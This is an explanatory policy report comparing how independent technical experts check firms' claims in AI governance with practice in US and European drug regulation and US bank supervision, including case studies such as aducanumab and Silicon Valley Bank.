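# Where independent technical expertise sits in AI governance, compared with drug, financial and nuclear regulation

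## What independent technical expertise does for a regulator

Independent technical capacity means the people, tools and access that let someone other than a regulated firm test the firm's technical claims. Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear plants draw on government reviewers, bank examiners, state laboratories and university scientists. Governments that want to regulate AI have far less to draw on. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, employ most of the people who understand them, and control much of the computing power needed to test them seriously.

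Every regulator of a complicated product starts out knowing less about it than the firm does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. By the time a drug application reaches an official, the company has studied the compound for years. Similarly, a bank knows more about its borrowers, and a reactor operator more about its pumps, than the regulator does. Asking the firm for more documents closes only part of the gap, because the firm selects the data, performs the analysis and profits from a favourable decision. The official has to spot mistakes in the submission and also notice what the firm left out, which even a well-written submission does not reveal.

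*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes two sorts of opacity in AI. Developers treat training data and design choices as trade secrets, and the computation inside a model can be so complex that nobody can clearly explain how it arrived at an answer. A developer therefore knows much more than the regulator but may still not know everything its own product can do. Outside experts sometimes have to produce knowledge that the firm lacks, as well as obtain what it already knows.

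A government agency that buys a system may still depend on the supplier for technical knowledge about it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside contractor, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about the agency's own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely or on time, and later audits suffered.

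### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model stops qualifying as newer ones overtake it.

Such a model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or try to remove its safeguards, which is one reason many developers keep the weights secret. Training compute is the total number of basic arithmetic operations used in training. It is a crude guide to how capable a model will be, but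 lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might ask the model several hundred virology questions, or test whether it can break into a server on an isolated computer network. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers, while one with white-box access can also examine its internal workings.

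Developers often report their results in a system card, a document they write and publish alongside a new model to describe its tests, known risks and safeguards. As Brundage and colleagues point out, such public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result. They think some details should stay confidential and that many of these mean little without expert judgement, so an expert whom outsiders trust needs access to them.

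### Four jobs for an outside expert

An outside expert can set a test, run it (or repeat the firm's own test), interpret the result, and check on site whether the firm's reports are true. One person may do all four jobs, but they require different skills and equipment, so a regulator that can do one well may be unable to do another.

Setting the test means deciding what to measure and what counts as passing. A cancer drug trial can measure deaths, markers in the blood or the size of tumours, and the choice matters because a drug that shrinks tumours does not necessarily lengthen lives. Smakman and Davies conclude from British experience that regulators and independent bodies, not the regulated firms, should lead the development of such measures. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, gives an example of a firm shaping its own assessment. Pymetrics,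 which sold AI software for screening job applicants, claimed that its product had undergone a neutral third-party audit, but the company had framed the questions that the auditors asked.

Running a test takes equipment as well as skill. To recalculate a result that a firm has submitted, which specialists call confirmatory analysis, a regulator needs the data, software and computers, and in AI it also needs access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model.

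Adan and colleagues add that this does not prove Kenya could not have done so. They also coded twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it, never reached more than partial independence. That result follows partly from their definition of independence, which counts reliance on a supplier's goodwill against an evaluator. It is still a useful warning to a government that plans to hire skilled test designers but rely on others for the other resources.

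Interpreting test results is the job that outsiders most easily underrate. Suppose a model fails a hundred times to write working malicious code. It may lack the ability, the testers may have phrased their requests badly, or a safeguard that a determined attacker would remove may have blocked it. Someone has to decide which, and competent people will differ. Guha and colleagues describe a study in which health inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on whether to cite a major violation, even though their field had a written code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent, so the problem can be at least partly fixed. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be free to find the evidence insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by holding information back. They would also limit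 every finding to the version of the system that the evaluator examined.

Technical experts can also inspect a company on site. Before the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, its inspectors may visit the factory to check whether it is ready for commercial production, compare the actual manufacturing methods with those in the application, and audit the submitted data. A similar visit to an AI developer would establish, among other things, whether the company released the same model it tested. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance files and interviews with staff. But they judge that the highest level of assurance on their scale, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

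AI developers describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says third-party assessments can confirm claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. It says the company's internal team carries out the risk assessment, with outsiders supporting it where appropriate. This is sensible for a company that wants to know whether it has made a mistake, but a regulator has to decide whether to believe the company.

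### What independence consists of

People often speak of an evaluator as independent or not independent, as if there were a single switch. It is more accurate to look at five things separately:

- employment, meaning who can promote or dismiss the expert;
- money, meaning whether the expert's income depends on the firm through fees, shares or other contracts;
- choice of examiner, meaning who picked this expert and could have picked another;
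- access, meaning what the expert can see and who can cut it off;
- freedom to publish, meaning whether the expert needs anyone's permission to report the findings.

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks Dr Brandt, a virologist at a state university, to test whether its new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The university pays her salary, and she owns no shares in the developer and cannot be fired by it. But the developer chose her, pays her laboratory $80,000 for the work, gives her ten days with the model and no access to its internal workings, and may remove anything it considers confidential before she publishes. She is fully independent of the developer in her employment, not at all in how she was chosen, and partly in funding, access and publication.

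The developer may neither choose nor pay a ministry scientist who tests its model, and he may be free to publish whatever he likes. But if he can use only the version of the model that any customer can use, his report that he found nothing dangerous would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

Adan and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's autonomy from its ability to run and repeat tests and its ability to keep going over time, and treat all three as necessary. Access affects independence as well as competence, because a firm that grants access can also withdraw it, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. For that reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluators who work inside a developer with continuing access, recommends settling access rights by contract in advance, including a procedure for obtaining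 more access when something unexpected turns up.

The best evidence that independence changes results comes from research on who chooses and pays the auditor. According to Guha and colleagues, studies across several industries find that audits are more accurate when the audited firm neither chooses nor pays the auditor, when the auditor cannot sell it other services, and when the two have no long-standing relationship. Randomised trials of environmental audits found that auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid with government money. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. A second inspector can discover a false reading by measuring a factory's emissions again, but two honest evaluators of an AI model may disagree and have no agreed measurement to settle the matter. This seems to make a paying client's influence harder to detect in AI without making it any weaker.

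Companies can also publicize an audit's result while making the audit itself hard to scrutinize. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. It appears to have kept the audit's scope narrow, and it required anyone who wanted to read the audit to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Contracts and payrolls don't show every tie between evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern that the small pool of qualified AI evaluators shares social circles, and much of its thinking about risk, with the developers' staff. An evaluator could satisfy every item on the list above and still overlook what the developer overlooked, for the same reasons.

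### Five questions to put to any regime

These distinctions reduce to five questions, which apply equally to a drug reviewer, a bank examiner, a nuclear laboratory and an AI evaluator:

1. Who employs the experts?
2. What may they see?
3. What method do they use?
4. Who pays them, and who chooses them?
5. What follows from their findings?

Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how everyone interprets the results.

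The question about method matters because an independent expert using an unproven test can be confidently wrong. American drug guidance calls for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and nuclear licensing guidance covers comparing computer predictions about reactor accidents with experiments. AI evaluators often have no validated method, and Kalkar and colleagues think they should have to disclose when they lack one.

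This report treats who pays for expert work and who decides whether it happens as one question because the same party often does both, but they can be different parties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order an expert review of a firm, known as a skilled person review, and make the firm pay for it.

British drug regulators can revoke a medicine's authorisation if reports of harm warrant it. An equally damning report on an AI model may not oblige anyone to act, in which case the evaluator has only given advice, however well paid, well informed and outspoken they are.

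### Why drugs, finance and nuclear power

Two studies help to explain why these sectors are familiar comparisons for AI. Smakman and Davies examined British regulation of drugs, finance and climate emissions (not nuclear power) because those fields seemed to them to share a few powerful firms, opaque systems, fast-moving products and much uncertainty about effects, though they warn that the fields "do not map neatly" onto AI. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a study from the think tank IAPS, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers had mostly picked earlier cases by intuition. They scored US federal agencies on how many restrictions their rules impose, the share of staff with doctorates, fines on large companies, and how often the rules mention assessing risk and uncertainty. The Federal Reserve ranked in the 100th percentile, four other financial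 regulators in the 99th, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 98th and the Food and Drug Administration in the 97th. The Environmental Protection Agency scored higher than all of these, with nearly twice the Federal Reserve's raw score, so the ranking supports the usual choices without singling them out. It is also a poor measure of independent expertise, because it counts doctorates among an agency's staff but not the outside laboratories and advisers the agency can call on, and there was no separate staff figure for the Food and Drug Administration. Comparing mature regimes can show how each form of support works and where it has failed, but not how much safer the outside experts made drugs, banks or reactors, since lawsuits, licensing and the firms' own caution were at work in the same years. Nor can it show that arrangements developed over decades, often after a scandal, would work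 for a product that changes every few months.

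## Drugs, where companies run the trials and public reviewers re-analyse the data

A company that wants to sell a new drug pays for almost all the testing and runs most of it, using its own staff or contractors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seldom tests the drug on people itself. Its reviewers can still reach their own conclusions, because the company must set its methods before it sees the results, hand over the raw data and let inspectors into its sites. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The reviewers are federal employees, and the company has no say in who reviews its application, though industry fees now cover most of the budget for regulating human drugs.

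Suppose a made-up company, Halvorsen, hopes to show that its heart failure pill keeps patients out of hospital.

### Animal studies and the Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Halvorsen first needs evidence that the pill is safe enough to try in people. The company, or a private laboratory it hires, gives the compound to rats and other animals and looks for organ damage, birth defects and cancers. These studies must follow good laboratory practice, the legal rules for running and recording safety studies. Each study needs a written protocol and one named director who is responsible for it. A quality assurance unit, independent of the study staff, checks the work and compares the final report with the records. The laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens so that an FDA inspector can trace a figure in the report back to a particular animal. The FDA can disqualify a laboratory that breaks the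 rules.

The rules came out of a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, which in the early 1970s was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. According to Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, it had carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 percent of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories. Wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of caged rats. Staff left dead rats to rot until pathologists could not use the tissue, and replaced them with live animals without recording the change. A laboratory assistant, Philip Smith, later testified that his superior, Paul Wright, made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals.

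The chemical company Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer, shared some of the blame. When Bio-Test sent it a draft report in 1975 describing one of its products as "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked for the wording to be changed to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and the laboratory agreed. Wright had come to Bio-Test from Monsanto and went back there afterwards. Rosner and Markowitz have both been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, so their account calls for some caution, but they rely heavily on the company's internal memos and on court records.

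In 1976 FDA staff noticed inconsistent data in one Bio-Test study and began checking the laboratory's others. By then the agency had approved an antibacterial ingredient for soaps and lotions based on the laboratory's reports. In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two former colleagues of fraud. *35 Years of GLP in Germany*, a history of the laboratory rules that followed, also names the drug company G.D. Searle, whose failings came out at the same congressional hearings. The FDA proposed the rules in 1976 and issued them in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. The agency attributes them to its own inspections in the 1970s in *Part I*, a background page for its inspection programme.

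Good laboratory practice rules make fraud harder, but they don't ensure that an experiment is well designed. A laboratory can keep perfect records of a test that was never sensitive enough to find the harm. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, write that the rules were originally meant to improve record keeping in contract laboratories, and object that regulators had come to treat compliance as a mark of scientific quality. The dispute concerned bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, the FDA gave special weight to two industry-funded studies that met the rules, and much less to a large number of government-funded studies that did not.

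### Trials that the company pays for

Halvorsen now sends its animal results and its plan for human trials to the FDA, which has 30 days to block the trials. An ethics board also has to approve the plan. Human testing usually begins with a few dozen volunteers, moves on to a few hundred patients, and finishes with one or two large trials that determine whether the application succeeds.

Few companies run a large trial alone. Halvorsen hires a contract research organisation, a firm that drug companies pay to run laboratory studies or clinical trials. The firm signs up perhaps 150 hospitals, trains their staff, checks their paperwork and assembles the data. Hospital doctors enrol the patients and record what happens to them. A computer randomly assigns each patient to the pill or an identical dummy. Halvorsen pays everyone running the trial, directly or indirectly, but a doctor would find it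 hard to favour the company because neither she nor her patients know who is taking the drug.

Before anyone sees the results, Halvorsen also has to write down the main outcome, the number of patients and the method of analysis. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever came out best. Suppose the pill does nothing, and each of 20 unrelated outcomes has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

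The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for regulating AI, points out that FDA staff and the company jointly decide a trial's main outcomes, or end points. The agency therefore influences the trial years before it receives any data. Some end points, such as tumour size, are surrogates, meaning quicker measurements that stand in for what patients care about.

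During the trial, a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they accumulate and can see which patients got the drug. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, if it is working so well that withholding it would be wrong, or if it has almost no chance of succeeding. The company usually chooses and pays the board's members. The safeguard is that the interim results are kept from people at the company who might be tempted to change the trial in response.

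### Re-analysis and inspection

Halvorsen's application contains the company's reports and the data on every patient: when each one entered the trial, what the tests showed at each visit, who went to hospital, who dropped out and why. FDA rules call for standard electronic formats, so a reviewer can load the files and start work without asking the company for help. A team of physicians, statisticians, toxicologists, pharmacologists and chemists then spends months reviewing them.

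The statisticians first try to reproduce the company's main result, then change the company's assumptions to see whether it still holds. Suppose Halvorsen gave 1,000 patients the pill and 1,000 a placebo, and 120 of those on the pill went to hospital, compared with 150 of those on the placebo, a reduction of 20 percent. But 60 patients on the pill left the trial early, compared with only 20 on the placebo, and the company counted none of them as having gone to hospital. If an FDA statistician assumes that half of the patients who left each group did, the totals become 150 and 160, and the benefit shrinks to about 6 percent. She may decide that her assumption is too harsh, but she could not have done the calculation from a summary that gave only the 20 percent figure.

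Physicians on the team read the records of individual patients who died or who stopped taking the pill because of side effects. They may disagree with the company about whether the drug caused the death or side effects. University researchers also re-analyse drug trials sometimes, but the FDA's staff do it routinely and before the drug goes on sale.

Re-analysis would not catch a hospital that invented its patients carefully enough. FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the hospitals, often those that enrolled many patients or reported unusually good results, and compare the submitted data with the original medical records. They can also inspect the contract research organisation and the factory.

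FDA investigators inspect only a fraction of the sites, and that fraction depends on staffing. *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an earlier GAO finding that investigators were leaving because of low pay and constant travel, and that the FDA was inspecting less clinical research as a result. The shortage predated the mass layoffs of 2025. The FDA agreed with the GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by December 2025.

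### Outside advisers, refusal and surveillance

When an application raises a hard scientific question, the FDA can call an advisory committee of outside experts, mostly university physicians and statisticians. They read the briefing papers, hear from the company, the agency and the public, and then hold a vote that the FDA does not have to follow.

A meeting on 30 April 2026 illustrates some of what such committees do well and badly. AstraZeneca wanted approval for camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, based on a trial in which doctors switched patients to it when a blood test found a mutation, before the cancer had visibly grown. The committee voted 6 to 3 against. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended without a vote, told McKenzie in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that some members kept returning to the lack of a survival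 benefit, although the trial was too small to measure one reliably and both the company and the FDA had said so at the start. She would have voted yes. But the members also asked whether the chosen end point mattered to patients, a question that reviewers who agreed to that end point years earlier may be slow to reopen.

That was the first committee meeting on a drug in nine months. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025, against an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against the committee in three of the seven cases, compared with 16 percent of cases from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend in how often the FDA disagrees with its committees, and one of the three decisions went against the company, refusing a drug the committee had supported.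 The fall in the number of meetings is harder to dismiss. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because they were redundant and took a lot of work.

The FDA also decides who sits on a committee, and outsiders add independence only if they are selected for their expertise. In July 2026 a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, small protein-like compounds popular with the political movement around the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the panel met, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. In September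 2026 the FDA announced a nationwide search for new committee members.

At the end of the review, the FDA either approves Halvorsen's pill or sends a letter explaining why it will not. Companies answer awkward questions, repeat analyses and open their files because the FDA can refuse approval, and without approval they earn nothing from the drug in the United States.

The FDA's position is weaker once the drug is on sale. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, companies must pass on the reports they receive, and FDA scientists search health records for patterns. This monitoring is needed because trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The FDA can require further studies, change the label or seek a withdrawal. But the AI Now Institute says the agency's ability to act and its record of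 acting successfully both drop significantly after approval.

### Aducanumab

The approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known recent case of FDA leaders overriding much of the independent expert advice they had.

Biogen ran two trials of almost identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients with early Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When the company analysed fuller data some months later, it found conflicting results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo. Scans showed swelling or small bleeds in the brains of roughly four in ten high-dose patients, most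 of whom had no symptoms.

Biogen argued that a change to the protocol partway through had allowed more patients to receive the full dose, and that EMERGE had benefited more because it had enrolled its patients later. This was plausible, but the company proposed it only after seeing the results. The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, but the agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, disagreed with them on the same patient-level data. He thought that the second trial contradicted the first, that the difference in doses did not adequately explain the contradiction, and that Biogen needed to run another trial.

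In November 2020, the FDA presented both opinions to its advisory committee in a briefing document that agency staff had written jointly with Biogen, with Massie's review in an appendix. Of the 11 voting members, one said that EMERGE alone provided strong evidence that the drug worked, eight said it did not and two were uncertain. The members were also asked whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given everything else they had seen. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

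In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, using a procedure called accelerated approval. This lets the agency accept a surrogate end point that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The drug clearly reduced amyloid, but the committee had not voted on whether this was likely to help patients, and an FDA official had told its members that the agency was not relying on amyloid in that way. Three members resigned after the approval.

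Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year. They also criticised the agency for not keeping proper records of its contacts with the company. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited payment mostly to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and Biogen gave it up in 2024.

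The decision had serious defenders, because patients with a fatal disease had no treatment that slowed it and some would accept the risk of an unproven one. In 2022 another antibody that removes amyloid, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial, so amyloid removal now looks more credible as a surrogate than it did in 2021. That result doesn't justify how the FDA handled aducanumab, since the agency changed the basis for approval after its advisers had rejected the evidence on the original one.

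Massie, a government statistician, could find and document the weaknesses because he had access to the data. The FDA publishes its reviews, so anyone could read what he found, and Medicare's officials and many hospitals then reached their own conclusions. But only officials above Massie had the power to refuse the drug.

### Europe's national experts and control laboratories

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) employs relatively few of the scientists who assess drugs for the European Union. National governments nominate most members of its main scientific committee. For each application, the committee appoints two members to lead separate assessments, drawing on reviewers at their national agencies and on outside specialists. The committee debates the two reports and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission takes the legal decision. The committee recommended refusing aducanumab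 in December 2021.

With this arrangement, no single government employs all the reviewers, so a hiring freeze in one country affects only some of them. Two teams from different agencies also review each application. But European regulators have traditionally depended more than the FDA on the company's own analysis. They could ask for patient-level data but did not routinely receive it, and the EMA began a pilot on analysing such data only in 2022. Like the FDA, the EMA relies largely on fees from companies, and it passes part of them to the national agencies that do the assessments.

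Europe also has a network of official medicines control laboratories, where public scientists test samples of medicines themselves. A department of the Council of Europe coordinates their work. Chemists might take a batch of Halvorsen's pills from a wholesaler and measure whether each pill contains the stated dose, dissolves properly and is free of impurities. For vaccines and medicines made from human blood, a control laboratory can check each batch before the company may sell it. (The FDA has similar powers over batches of vaccines.) Public scientists can run these tests because measuring the contents of a pill takes a modest sample, standard equipment and a published method. The tests cannot show whether the pill keeps people out of hospital, so Europe relies on the company's trials for that, as the United States does.

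### Staff, money and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

GAO counted the equivalent of 19,744 full-time employees at the FDA in the 2024 budget year, twice as many as in 2008, with 7,542 of them working on human drugs. The agency's budget for 2026 is $7.07 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Fees from regulated companies provide $3.64 billion of that, or 52 percent. For human drugs, fees provide 73 percent of the $2.5 billion budget, up from 48 percent in 2008.

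In 2025 the Trump administration laid off thousands of health officials and encouraged others to retire. The number of employees at the FDA's drug centre fell 19 percent, from 6,044 in October 2024 to 4,888 at the end of 2025, according to the agency's table *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research Net Hiring Data*. The smaller centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products shrank by 18 percent. The trade publisher Citeline reported that the layoffs fell heavily on people who supported the reviewers, such as project managers and policy staff. Senior scientists also left.

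Rebuilding has been slow. In the summer of 2026 FDA officials said they wanted to hire 2,200 people across the agency and had about 600 in the process of joining (BioSpace, *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year's DOGE cuts*). By the end of September the drug centre had a net gain of ten staff (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*). In November the FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

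It is hard to show that the cuts have made reviews worse. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, by the consultancy The FDA Group, reports an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 new drugs approved in 2025, which found that reviewers had met nearly all their deadlines. But an analysis of approved drugs leaves out applications that the FDA refused or left undecided. A statistician with twice the workload can also still meet a deadline by running fewer checks, and nobody outside the agency would notice until a problem with a drug emerged. Janet Woodcock and Richard Pazdur, two of the FDA's most experienced former leaders, said at a meeting in 2026 that the agency was strained and short of expertise, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA officials express concerns around remaining expertise, political influence at agency*.

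The other worry is who makes the decision. Under a programme that began in 2025, the commissioner can offer very fast reviews for drugs that serve "national priorities", and the White House has announced such offers alongside drug companies' promises to cut prices. Some FDA staff and outside experts told the Associated Press that the programme was moving decisions from career scientists to political leaders, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track drug program*. Tidmarsh declined to sign approvals under it, as did another senior official, Sara Brenner, who doubted its legality. The health department replied that the programme puts scientific review first. On 1 December 2026 Brenner became the agency's acting commissioner for the second time, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting'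 commissioner*. Civil service employment keeps reviewers independent of drug companies but protects them much less from their own government.

### Whether user fees capture the agency

Congress introduced fees for prescription drugs in 1992, mainly because reviews were taking too long. Critics say that the FDA has since come to treat the companies as its customers, and Kennedy has more crudely called it a "sock puppet" of the industry. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. According to GAO, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry every five years, including how quickly it will decide on applications, and the fees are tied to those commitments.

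The most troubling evidence comes from a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data behind the finding. If the finding is right, the likely cause is haste, and critics need not assume that any reviewer was trying to please a company.

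Defenders of the fees can point out that a company pays for its application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. A formula in the law sets the total that the FDA may collect, so approving one more drug does not enlarge the budget. The law also contains conditions meant to stop Congress from using the fees to replace public money. Without the fees, the agency would have far fewer statisticians to challenge the companies. Massie opposed Biogen even though he worked in a drug centre that depended heavily on fees.

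The defenders seem to be right about decisions on individual drugs. Companies pay for the review but, unlike a firm hiring its own auditor, do not choose the reviewers. The defenders have a weaker answer on the negotiations, where companies help decide what the agency promises to do quickly and therefore what it has less time for. Congress could instead fund the reviewers from taxes and keep the same rules on data, inspection and refusal.

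The administration's budget request for 2027 would cut public money for the FDA's human drugs programme and raise the industry's share of its funding to 75 percent. The current fee programmes for drugs and medical devices all expire by the end of the 2027 budget year, according to the National Law Review, so the FDA has to agree on its next goals with the companies while it is still short of reviewers.

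## Finance, where supervisors examine banks directly and firms pay their own auditors

Drug companies pay for their reviews but cannot pick the reviewers, and much the same is true of banks and their government examiners. But a bank also chooses and pays the accounting firm that audits its published accounts and, usually, the rating agency that grades the bonds it sells. Finance has had both arrangements for decades, so it offers some of the best evidence on whether an examiner's findings depend on who picks and pays the examiner.

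Governments examine banks partly because the public bears some of the cost when one fails. Most of the money a bank lends is owed to depositors and other creditors. The rest, called capital, belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of loans and $8 of capital is insolvent once it loses more than $8. Supervisors therefore need to know how much a bank could lose, and the first estimate comes from the bank's own models.

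### Checking a bank's risk model

Suppose a made-up American bank, Pellworth, has lent $10 billion to 2,000 mid-sized companies. Its statisticians have built a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting (failing to repay on time) within a year, based on the borrower's debts, earnings and payment record. Pellworth uses the estimates to set interest rates and decide how much money to hold against losses.

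Other Pellworth employees, called validators, who had no part in building the model, are the first to check it. They check whether the method suits its purpose and whether the data resemble the loans the bank makes now, and they compare the predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 1 percent of the companies, or 20, would default last year, and 35 did. If companies defaulted independently, chance would push the number above 30 in little more than one year in a hundred. But companies tend to fail together in a recession, so a validator has to work out how much of the excess the economy explains before concluding that the model is wrong. She also has to be willing to tell her employer that it is holding too little money.

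In 2011 American supervisors issued guidance on this work, known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" by people with the skill and standing to force changes. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation and independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three regulators, stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that examiners can still criticise a bank if they link its poor handling of models to unsafe practices or a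 breach of the law. An examiner who merely thinks Pellworth's validation is weak has weaker grounds for criticism than before.

The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out. The regulators said they would ask for information about these separately.

Government examiners provide the next check. They work for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, depending on the bank's licence. A full-time team examines each of the largest banks, in some cases from offices inside the bank. Examiners can demand almost any record, including the validators' reports and the minutes of board meetings. They read the validators' work, question the people who did it, and check a sample of loan files to see whether the bank has graded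 its borrowers honestly, but they seldom rebuild a model themselves. If something is wrong, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential instruction to fix it. Their agencies can also lower the bank's rating, which may block a merger, and can fine the bank or remove its managers.

The FDA publishes its drug reviews, but bank examiners keep their reports secret, mainly because bad news could start a run on the bank. Outsiders usually find out what the examiners knew only after a bank has failed.

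Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The Comptroller's office gets its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, and the Federal Reserve charges the largest banks and also draws on its own investment income. A bank can't hire or dismiss an examiner, but it can sometimes switch agencies by changing its licence. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it had to sell itself to Bank of America. Congress later abolished the agency.

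### Silicon Valley Bank and the cuts in supervision staff

Examiners can understand a problem and still fail to stop it. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank breached its own limit on the risk from rising interest rates. It then changed its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. Late that year Federal Reserve examiners told the bank that its interest-rate modelling was unreliable. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

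Officials have drawn different lessons from the failure. Michelle Bowman, who took charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve in 2025, believes that minor procedural faults distracted examiners and that committees gave them an excuse not to act. An independent review she commissioned found that examiners had been slow (The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*). In June 2026 she told Congress that many of the examiners' outstanding findings at banks concerned procedure or documentation (Starling Insights, *US Fed’s Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities*, 2026).

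Bowman also set out to shrink her division in Washington from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). She hoped to make the cuts mainly through retirements and voluntary departures. Michael Barr, her predecessor and still a Federal Reserve governor, objected that they would make supervisors slower and less forceful. He said it had taken nearly a decade to build up the staff, Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) reported.

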